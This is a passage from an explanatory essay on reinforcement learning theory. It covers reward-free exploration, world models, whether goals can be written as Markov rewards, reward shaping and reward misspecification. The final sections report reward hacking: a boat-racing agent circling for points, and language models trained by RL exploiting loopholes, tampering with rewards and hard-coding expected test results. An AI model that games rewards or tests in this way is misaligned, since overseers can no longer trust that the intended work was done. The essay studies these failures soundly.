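Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They study worlds called linear MDPs, in which a list of d known numbers, φ(s, a), describes each state and action, and the transition probabilities are

p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

for some unknown μ. What the agent learns in one state now carries over to states with similar features, so it can cope even with infinitely many states. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that about d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every reward. They also prove that some linear MDPs require about d²H²/ε² episodes for just one reward, even if the agent knows it from the start. Apart from the powers of H, the two costs are the same.

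A table is a special case of a linear MDP, with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA. The results are still compatible, because the hard case in the proof is a linear MDP that isn't a table. In it, the agent makes one decision, choosing any direction in a d-dimensional space, and its chance of success depends on how closely that direction matches a hidden one.

Every choice in this problem depends on all d hidden numbers, so even an agent with a single reward has to learn all of them. With K tries, it has in effect K/d tries for each number, and each estimate is off by about √(d/K). The d errors combine to about d/√K, and reducing this to ε takes d²/ε² tries. In a table, by contrast, each action has its own outcomes, and an agent with one reward needs only one average for each action. In linear MDPs, preparing for one reward takes as many tries as preparing for every reward because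 a single reward can be as hard as all of them, not because preparing for every reward has become easier.

The practical gain comes from replacing the number of states with the number of features. With 20 features and the same H and ε, the leading term for preparing for every reward falls from 400 billion episodes to 4 billion. The proved minimum for one reward is only 4 million, so the two bounds differ by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 in this example. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better proofs to raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one. The agent also has to know the right features in advance, and the usefulness of successor features depended on a similar choice.

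### The cost in memory and computation

An agent also has to store what it learns, and a network has a limited number of weights. An agent rewarded only in C gains nothing by using weights to store the fact that "down" leads to D rather than E. In a real building, irrelevant details such as the pattern of the carpet vastly outnumber relevant ones, but an agent that prepares for every reward can't ignore any of them. Value-equivalent models save capacity by leaving such details out. An exact forward-backward representation has to keep them, so it needs at least one dimension for every state-action pair.

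How much a network discards in practice depends on its size and training. The pressure to discard information is strongest on a small network trained for a long time on one task, for example to give a robot a fast copy of a large model's behaviour. A large network that stops training early may have room for a lot of information its task doesn't require.

The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* raises another concern, the computation required. Its title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A commenter objected that the thesis is mainly about whether people could build a system with any given goal. The essay instead discusses a system that can switch between arbitrary goals while running.

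The clearest design for such a system keeps the world model, the reward function and the planner separate, so that anyone can replace the reward function alone. But the planner has to search at every step. With four actions, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves, and a planner that checked them all would do so again after each move. A network that has learned Q only has to compare four numbers at each step, because it did the equivalent of the search once, during training. Researchers call this amortisation. But the network's numbers are valid only for the reward it trained on.

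The essay concludes that full flexibility is one end of a tradeoff, and that developers should neither expect it by default nor treat it as the ideal. The essay has no measurements, but in the humanoid experiments the planner was far slower than Meta Motivo. Meta Motivo also accepts new rewards, because it amortises planning across a whole range of them. This lowers quality, since the specialists earned more reward, but it gives developers a third option besides slow planners and fast specialists.

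Another comment on the essay makes a related point about foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. These models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which includes most goals people are likely to have. Those are far fewer than all possible goals, but they may be all that users need.

### Planning with a world model

Using a world model doesn't remove the need for extensive exploration. Steps 3 and 4 of Jin and colleagues' algorithm already build one and plan with it, and the episode counts above show how much experience the model needs to be accurate enough. A world model is useful because it stores what the agent has learned in a form that doesn't depend on any reward.

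Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes several ways to use this knowledge. The agent can plan each time it has to make a decision, or practise inside the model and learn a policy from the simulated experience. Practising lets the agent do the heavy computation before it has to act. When the reward changes, the agent needs more practice but no more real experience. Zhu also describes systems that learn prediction and action selection together, so that a policy can share the model's knowledge.

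Small errors in a world model add up over a long plan. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, derive a limit on this effect that holds for any policy and any reward. Let η be the total error in the model's transition probabilities for an action, and suppose it is the same everywhere. If eₕ is the largest possible error in the predicted return from step h onwards, then with no discount

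eₕ ≤ (H − h)η + eₕ₊₁

The first term is the error caused by a wrong prediction at this step, which can affect all the remaining reward. The second is the error carried over from later steps. The total error over all steps is at most ηH(H − 1)/2.

Suppose "right" always leads to B, but the model assigns probability 99.5% to B and 0.5% to D. The total error is η = 0.01. If every action has an error of this size, the predicted return for a 10-step plan is off by at most 0.45, out of a possible 10. For 100 steps, the limit is 49.5 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. These errors can also count twice in planning, because the model may underestimate the return of the best plan and overestimate that of the plan chosen, as Jin and colleagues' proof makes explicit.

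Kaufmann and colleagues use this limit to direct exploration. Their agent keeps a running upper bound on its errors, always heads for where the bound is largest, and stops when it is small enough. The number of episodes required is about

(SAH⁴/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a large number of states this is roughly H⁴S²A/ε², an improvement on Jin and colleagues' H⁵S²A/ε².

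The limit describes the worst case, and real errors can partly cancel. Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from a simulated arm, and policies trained inside that model did almost as well as possible on new tasks. Many agents also keep their plans short. DreamerV3, a model-based agent, simulates only 16 steps and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward after that. Fewer simulated steps leave less room for errors to build up, but the value function is tied to one reward, so the agent has to relearn it when the reward changes.

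### Training on many rewards to get better at one

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learning about other tasks hurts an agent that has only one, as the capacity argument implies, and mostly found the opposite.

The method applies to rewards with several components, such as a walking robot's speed, posture and energy use. A specification ψ says how to combine the components, for example by giving each a weight. The specification ψ* describes the task the designer wants. The agent always acts according to ψ*, but it stores the reward components of each step separately. When it replays a step, it picks ψ* about half the time and a different specification otherwise, then calculates the reward under that specification and updates Q(s, a, ψ). This is like hindsight replay with rewards in place of goals. The alternative specifications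 come either from multiplying the weights by random factors between 0.25 and 4 or from the reward functions of related tasks.

Nauman and colleagues added this to existing algorithms and scored the agents only on the original task. Final performance rose by about 10% across 23 simulated control tasks, and by the same amount on 9 tasks where the agent saw only images. On a group of tasks with a simulated dog, where the algorithm was already learning several tasks together, the new version needed less than half as much experience to reach 80% performance. The extra computation made each update about 10% slower.

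Learning about other rewards clearly helped a critic with 2.5 million parameters but didn't help one with 0.3 million. This supports the capacity argument's claim that knowledge about other rewards takes up room. But even the small critic did no worse on average than one that learned a single reward, so any harm from learning the others was hard to detect.

In tests on eight humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues removed one alternative reward at a time and measured the effect on learning. Including a reward helped by 2% on average, with effects ranging from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. Rewards tended to help more when they were less correlated with the original, and when their updates more often pulled the critic's weights in a conflicting direction. These are correlations among 48 pairs of rewards, so they don't establish why the method works. The critic may learn little from a similar reward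 that it wouldn't have learned anyway.

The agents could also respond to new specifications without further training. On three tasks with altered rewards, such as a different running speed or standing height, they scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent. Their score was close to that of an agent that had also explored under the alternative rewards and had three times as much experience. Performance fell as the requested reward moved further from the original.

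We would expect this decline from the five-state world. If the original reward is in C, the agent will mostly go right, and relabelling its steps can teach it little about D. An agent that explores under many rewards would visit D more often. In Nauman and colleagues' tests, such agents did slightly better on the original task than agents trained on one reward, but worse than agents that explored for that task alone.

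Nauman and colleagues also compared their method with forward-backward representations and universal successor features on 10 tasks, with 500,000 steps of experience. Both did much worse than their method on the original rewards and on the alternatives. This setup favours reward conditioning, because forward-backward methods normally learn from much larger and more varied datasets. The results still show that a method designed to handle every reward can be a poor choice when experience is limited and the designer roughly knows what the rewards will be.

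Li and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion as these experiments. Preparing for a limited set of likely rewards often takes few extra resources and can even improve performance on the main task, whereas a guarantee that covers every reward takes many. For most designers, only the limited preparation seems worthwhile.

### The "Hope function"

An informal online discussion raised the question of whether agents need specially designed predictions at all. It began with a proposal for a "Hope function", which gives a list of the states the agent expects to visit rather than a single number like Q. Each state is weighted by the reward the agent will get there. The agent could learn the function with a version of the Bellman equation.

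In the five-state world with the reward in C, the list for an agent at A that goes right would be 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, which sums to the ordinary value, 0.5. The proposer argued that reward alone is too sparse a training signal. Values spread backwards one step at a time, so an agent that discovers a shortcut may take a long time to benefit from it. A network that has to predict a whole list should develop richer features and adapt faster. The list would also show people where the agent's predicted reward comes from.

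As one reply noted, the Hope function is close to the successor representation, but the successor representation is more reusable. The Hope function multiplies each predicted time by the reward in that state, which replaces the times for A and B with zeros. If the designer moves the reward to B, the Hope function values going right at 0 instead of 0.5. The proposer argued that the weighting focuses the agent on outcomes it can achieve rather than on things that might just happen. But the weighting also ties the prediction to one reward again.

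A second critic thought such designs would become unnecessary because an agent with a good world model can work out the consequences of a shortcut by planning, without further experience. The critic also expected a large network trained on enough varied behaviour, with a task description in its input, to develop any successor-like predictions it needs by itself. The proposer answered that model-based agents such as DreamerV3 still depend on learned values for anything beyond a short plan, and that someone would still have to decide what feedback the network learns from.

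Later work gives each side some support. Nauman and colleagues' results fit the claim that a richer training signal helps, although their extra signals were other rewards rather than lists of states, and they didn't test the Hope function. They also found that an ordinary critic with the reward specification as an input beat two methods based on successor predictions, which favours the critic. The success of the team of language-model agents that beat Minecraft from written instructions also favours the critic.

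Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero both depend on a specially designed successor measure, so "unnecessary" is too strong. They also take a task description as input, so they combine the two approaches that the discussion treated as alternatives.

There is less evidence that successor-like predictions emerge on their own. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that the policy of a general enough agent contains the environment's transitions in some form, but not that the agent's network stores them as successor predictions.

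The proposer's point about feedback still holds. Nauman and colleagues' agent can switch between rewards only because people had already written the components.

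## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

Even an agent that could perfectly maximize any reward function would be no use for a goal that no reward function can express. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis implies that no such goals exist. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number.

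Whether every goal can be written as a reward function depends on what counts as a goal and what inputs the reward function can take. Most results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, like every reward in the five-state world.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. It defines a task in three ways. The simplest is a set of acceptable policies, which must all tie for best. A task can also be an ordering of policies, which lets the designer mark some as good, some as tolerable and some as terrible. Or it can be an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For example, the designer might want the agent to reach the goal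 safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within twenty. A reward expresses the task if the returns from the starting state follow the order the task specifies.

For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their main example has two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a robot that alternates between rooms X and Y whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press a different colour in each room, so two policies are acceptable: red in X and blue in Y, or the reverse.

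Suppose some Markov reward made both of these policies optimal. The robot's return is x + y, where x and y are the discounted totals of its rewards in X and Y. The colour it presses in X determines x, and the colour it presses in Y determines y. The acceptable policies have returns of x(red) + y(blue) and x(blue) + y(red), and the unacceptable ones have returns of x(red) + y(red) and x(blue) + y(blue). The two returns in each pair add up to the same total. If the acceptable policies have returns of 10 each, the other two returns must add up to 20. Neither can be more than 10, because 10 is the best possible return, so both must be 10. All four policies are therefore optimal under this reward.

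Changing the discount or the transitions doesn't help. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that may travel in any of four directions as long as it never turns. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four allowed policies better than all others.

Another of the paper's examples is less troubling. Suppose state E in the five-state world offered two actions, and the designer accepted only the policy that goes right from A and would take the first action in E. An agent that starts at A never reaches E, so no reward can distinguish this policy from one that differs only in taking the second action there. But the designer seems to lose nothing as a result.

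Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which every acceptable policy must earn more than the rest, but the acceptable ones needn't tie. This helps when the robot only has to press red in at least one room. A reward of 1 for each red press ranks all three acceptable policies above pressing blue in both rooms, although no Markov reward could do that while making the three tie. The looser standard doesn't help with the task of pressing different colours, because the two acceptable policies' rewards add up to the same total as the other two's, so they can't both earn more than the others.

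### Finding a reward when one exists

For any of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or proves that there is none. It first calculates how much discounted time each policy spends on each state and action, using the same arithmetic as the successor representation. A requirement such as "this policy must beat that one" is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm uses linear programming to search for rewards that satisfy every inequality by the widest margin.

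Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With 20 states and two actions in each, a policy has 20 such neighbours. Checking these neighbours is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by a series of single-state changes, none of which makes it worse. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy has to pass through one of the neighbours to reach the acceptable set. If the neighbours are all worse than the acceptable policies, the starting policy must be too.

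The algorithm is efficient only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, as in many goal-reaching tasks, deciding whether a suitable reward function exists for an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both.

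They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in worlds with about four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies had less in common. So the button task isn't a rare exception, though a random set of policies may not resemble a goal that a person would have.

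In a further experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, and its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The designer accepted only two very cautious policies. With the algorithm's reward, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. However, the algorithm needed the acceptable policies as input, and a designer who can already list them has little need for a learning agent.

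### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from outcomes instead of policies. They define a goal as a set of preferences among histories (everything the agent observes and does) and among lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

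| Condition | What it demands | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring C to D, D to E and E to C |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which is better | Preferring a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome |
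| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any extra risk of injury, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting a different button each time |

The first four conditions hold exactly when each history can be assigned a utility u such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This already provides a kind of reward: at each step, the agent receives the change in the utility of its history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each one can depend on everything that came before.

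The fifth condition removes this dependence. For a step t and two possible continuations h and k, it requires

u(t, then h) − u(t, then k) = γ(t) [u(h) − u(k)]

If k is the empty history, with a utility of 0, this becomes

u(t, then h) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The utility of a single step can serve as its reward, and the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the steps that follow. This is the ordinary formula for the return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

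These conditions show what is wrong with Abel's examples. Two policies that differ only in the unreachable state E produce identical histories, so a designer who cares about outcomes has no reason to prefer either. The button task breaks the fifth condition, which allows an earlier step to weaken a preference between continuations but not to reverse it. The designer wants blue after red but red after blue, so the earlier step reverses the preference.

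Enlarging the state to include the last colour the robot pressed solves the button problem. A reward of 1 for pressing a different colour is then Markov and expresses the task.

This is the best reply available to a defender of the hypothesis, but it can make learning harder. Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states the agent must learn about. In the extreme case the state is the entire history, so no state ever recurs and a value table is useless. Someone also has to decide what the state should record, and that depends on the goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) builds a rival account on this dependence, in which an agent's goal determines its states. A person walking to a park can treat all routes as the same, but one who also wants coffee must distinguish the routes that pass a café. If this account is right, an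 agent's description of the world is never completely neutral between goals, although a detailed description can still serve many of them.

### When more memory doesn't help

A defender could also lower the standard and ask only that the reward make the right policy optimal. Any deterministic policy can meet this standard, since the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this standard too weak. Agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they might find instead. They therefore treat a task as an ordering of all policies, including stochastic ones.

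They first examine tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can replace the separate rewards only if the task ranks policies by a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of giving one objective absolute priority, maximising whichever objective is doing worst, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

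The five-state world is enough to show why. Suppose there are patients in C and D, and the robot can go to only one of them. It goes right from A with probability p. The patient in C then gets an expected 0.5p and the patient in D gets 1 − p. The designer wants to make the smaller of these as large as possible. The answer is p = ⅔, which gives each patient ⅓, since any other p would leave one of them with less. But under any single reward, the robot's expected return is

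p × Q(A, right) + (1 − p) × Q(A, down)

This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, unless it is flat and every p is equally good. No choice of reward can make it peak at ⅔.

Enlarging the state doesn't help here, because the robot makes only one decision and has nothing to remember. Even a reward that depends on the whole history would fail, because the designer prefers a lottery to either of its outcomes, which violates Independence. The defender could answer that such preferences are irrational, but many people would think it fair to give both patients a chance. The designer could instead add a third action, "draw lots", and reward the robot for taking it, but this works only because the designer has worked out the right lottery in advance.

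Limits on expected harm raise the same problem. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A scalar reward can express fixed exchange rates among these, but a rule such as "be as punctual as possible while keeping expected accidents below a set level" can violate both Independence and Continuity.

Risk aversion is a more mixed case. A risk-averse designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often model this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root of the return. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce such a utility from an existing return, at least for discounts of 0.5 or more. This is because if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their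 returns can differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

Memory does help here. If the state records how many coins the agent has collected, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the first coin and 0.41 for the second, so the total without discounting is the square root of the number of coins. But some attitudes to risk violate Independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points this out using the Allais paradox. In the usual version, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so no utility function fits both preferences.

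The last class Skalse and Abate consider is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer might want this to prevent irreversible damage, or because a simulation may have missed some dangers. In any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses the task. In the five-state world, for example, the designer could express "never go where C is out of reach" by penalising entering D. But that penalty would be a mistake if D had a path to C. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the transitions.

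In this case the goal refers to how the world works, so the reward can't be written without knowing the transition function. An agent with an accurate world model could work out the penalties, so this is a smaller obstacle for model-based agents than for model-free ones. Specialised reinforcement-learning algorithms already exist for some tasks in all three classes, so the limits of a single Markov reward don't apply to reinforcement learning as a whole.

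### Many rewards for one goal

If a goal can be written as a reward function, it can be written as infinitely many. For example, doubling every reward doubles every value, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Less obvious examples come from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress to speed up learning.

Shaping can go badly wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent on a simulated bicycle received extra reward for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect this reward over and over. The next year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid such loops. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

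F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards from a starting state s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. If the potentials are bounded and the discount is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Whatever the agent does, its return changes by that amount, so

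V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark the values under the new reward. In each state, every action loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

In the five-state world with the reward in C, suppose the potentials are the old values: 0.5, 1, 2, 0 and 0. The new value of every state is then 0. Going right from A now gives an immediate reward of 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0, and going down gives 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The agent can see after one step that going down is a mistake, whereas before, the value of C first had to spread back to A. A designer who knew the values wouldn't need the agent to learn them, but a rough guess, such as a potential that rises as the goal gets closer, can still help.

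So two agents can have the same goal and the same best policy but very different value functions. The new values contain no more information about the world, because anyone who knows the potentials can add them back and recover the old table, which is the same for the original world and its twin. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same assumes fixed potentials. Bahrpeyma notes that many current methods revise their shaping rewards during training, which requires separate proofs.

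*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward functions to sentences. An active sentence and its passive version have different forms but describe the same event. Similarly, Abel and Ho treat a reward function as an expression whose meaning is a set of preferences over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards add up and how the totals rank policies. On this view, potential-based shaping changes how a goal is expressed but keeps its meaning, at least in the sense that the best policies stay the same.

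### Other languages for goals

On this view, reward functions are one of several languages for goals, and we can compare these languages by what they can express and how easy they are to use. According to Abel and Ho, Markov rewards have the great practical advantage of suiting the Bellman equation, so an agent can calculate values efficiently. Other languages can express more, but some lack this advantage.

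Temporal logic describes what must happen over time. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, give the example

F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F C)) ∧ G ¬D

F means "at some point", X "from the next step", G "always", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not". If A, B, C and D are places, the agent must visit A, then B, then C, and must never enter D. In the five-state world, going right from A satisfies this formula and going down violates it. A formula for never entering a certain room is just as short, though that instruction is hard to express as a target state.

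To train an agent on such a formula, researchers usually convert it into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress. In this example, it would record whether the agent is still looking for A, B or C, has finished, or has failed. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state makes the task Markov, so an ordinary reward can express it. This kind of temporal logic therefore supports the defender's reply about enlarging the state, and gives a systematic way to decide what to record.

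In the worst case, the computation needed to convert a formula into an automaton grows as an exponential of an exponential in the number of basic conditions in the formula. A finite automaton also can't count without limit, so it can't check that a robot has delivered exactly as many boxes as it collected when the number of boxes is unlimited. Brozovich and colleagues avoid building the automaton. They train a network to predict from the agent's history whether it will satisfy the specification, and give that network's features to the policy. In grid worlds and with a simulated four-legged robot, their method outperformed automaton-based methods, and it also handled a counting task. Their proof that the features contain enough information assumes that different stages of progress always lead to different chances of success.

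Goals can also be represented as programs that produce rewards, as in work by Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) that Abel and Ho describe. Such a program can keep variables, so it could count the boxes and give a reward only when the numbers match. This still fits Sutton's hypothesis in spirit, since the agent receives a number to maximise, but the number can depend on the agent's past.

These languages also make it easier to combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another time wants the large piece and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for these two goals could send the rat straight to the large piece without getting either small one. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

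### Goals that nobody supplies

All of these languages assume that someone already has a goal to express. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own. The agent picks a target state g, receives a reward of 1 for being there, and judges each possible target by its expected prediction error. This is the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors it expects while pursuing that target. If V̂ is the agent's current value estimate, which stays fixed during the calculation, each error is

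δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

This is the original reward plus a shaping term with V̂ as the potential. The sum therefore collapses as before, and the expected prediction error is V(s) − V̂(s), the true value minus the agent's estimate.

For a given target, subtracting V̂ doesn't change the best policy. But it does change which target the agent chooses, because the estimates differ between targets. From A, D is worth 1 and C is worth 0.5, so an agent that chose targets by value would always go to D. Suppose the agent has already learned the correct value for D but still estimates C at 0. The expected prediction error is then 0 for D and 0.5 for C, so it chooses C. Once it has learned the correct value for C, that error falls to 0 too. The unreachable E has a value and an estimate of 0, so the agent never has a reason to try for it.

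Gershman connects this to experiments on children's play. When researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach, but when the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children tended to jump for a higher one. This behavior is consistent with an agent that looks for goals it can still learn from, but the experiments don't test Gershman's formula against other theories of curiosity. Gershman also hasn't yet turned the idea into a practical algorithm.

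The proposal is consistent with the reward hypothesis. Gershman accepts that one can rewrite any such agent as an ordinary one with a larger state that includes its current goal and estimates. Keeping the two levels separate saves computation, because an agent that has settled on a goal can plan in a much smaller space.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that the goals of living things violate the conditions themselves. It claims that Completeness fails because evolution produces organisms that survive well enough in different niches, and nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. But Completeness concerns how one agent ranks its own possible histories. A grasshopper could have complete preferences about its own life even if it can't be ranked against grass.

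Their argument about Independence is better. They concede that several drives, such as hunger and thirst, don't by themselves rule out a scalar reward, since a fixed formula can combine the drives and the state can include whatever changes their weights. But they argue that a drive often works as a minimum to satisfy instead of a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its expected risk within a limit might do best by deciding at random, with even odds, whether to forage. A scalar reward can't make that policy strictly better than both always foraging and never foraging, for the same reason that it can't make the robot divide its chances between two patients.

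A defender can reply that the animal may treat danger as a penalty that rises steeply as its body approaches a lethal state, rather than having a limit of this kind. A scalar reward can express such a penalty. Both accounts could fit an animal that usually stays safe. An experimenter could distinguish them by looking for an animal that keeps mixing its choices even when one option is clearly better than the other at any fixed exchange rate between food and risk.

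## What does dependence on reward design mean for specifying objectives?

Designers more often have trouble with ordinary goals than with goals that no reward can express. They write a reward that seems to match the goal, and the agent finds a way to earn it without achieving the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing performance.

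The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to always hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. Potential-based shaping would have made circling worthless, but the designers would still have needed a separate reward for finishing the race.

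OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, having people evaluate its behaviour, or training it on many similar games so that it would pick up a common-sense idea of what such games are for. OpenAI recognised that the last approach could fail too, because an agent that had met only small penalties for driving off the road might conclude that doing so never matters much.

The same problem occurs in language models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested them in four games with built-in loopholes, including one that involved tampering with the reward. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results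 directly into their code.

### Paying for the means

Asking people to evaluate the agent introduces another error, because people think ahead. Suppose someone wants the agent in the five-state world to reach C. They watch one clip of it moving from A to B and another of it moving from A to D, and they prefer the first because B leads to C. The usual way of learning a reward from such choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips, so it assigns B a higher reward than D, even though the person values B only as a step towards C.

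Marklund and colleagues call C a terminal goal, which people want for its own sake, and B an instrumental goal, which they want only as a means. In their model, people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. If both clips are single moves from the same state, the reward for that state cancels out, and the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The learning method wrongly treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the reward it learns is the value function plus a constant.

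This would do no harm in the five-state world. The agent would receive 0.5 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C, and it would still go right because it can't linger in B. Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example where lingering is possible, with states we can call Start, Ladder and Prize. Each attempt to leave Start succeeds with a small probability ε. On Ladder, the agent can stay or go on to Prize, which leads back to Start. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

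The numbers below are for ε = 1/15 and a reward of 20 for Prize. A state's value here is the future reward the agent can expect beyond the long-run average, and Start's value is set to 0.

| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Ladder | −1 | 16.8 |
| Prize | 20 | 18.9 |

A full round takes 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 steps on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying on Ladder forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result, but Ladder has a high value because Prize is only one step away.

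Now suppose the designer's reward is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is the degree of conflation. With β = 0.13, the agent gets 1.31 for each step on Ladder, while a full round earns it only 1.24 per step. So it stays on Ladder, and a reward that is 87% correct has produced the worst possible behaviour. If Prize paid 1,000 and leaving Start took 1,000 steps on average, a β of just over 0.002 would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that this holds in general for their example: however slight the conflation, a large enough prize and a small enough ε make the worst policy the best one under the designer's reward.

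Using the value function as a potential would be safe, because the agent couldn't collect more reward by waiting. It could if the reward were equal to the value, because it would receive that reward again at every step.

Two conditions make the example fragile. The agent can't return often to the state people really want, and it can easily remain in a state that is valuable only as a step toward it. The game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with a reward learned partly from human preferences. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

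Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exposure therapy starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward counts each short success as good in itself, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI earns the most reward by never moving the patient past the first minute. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues accept that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The video game shows that the problem can occur outside the three-state example, but not how common it is.

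### Reading the reward as evidence

An agent could allow for the designer's mistakes instead of taking the reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach. A designer usually has particular training situations in mind and checks that the reward works in those, so the agent treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with those situations in mind.

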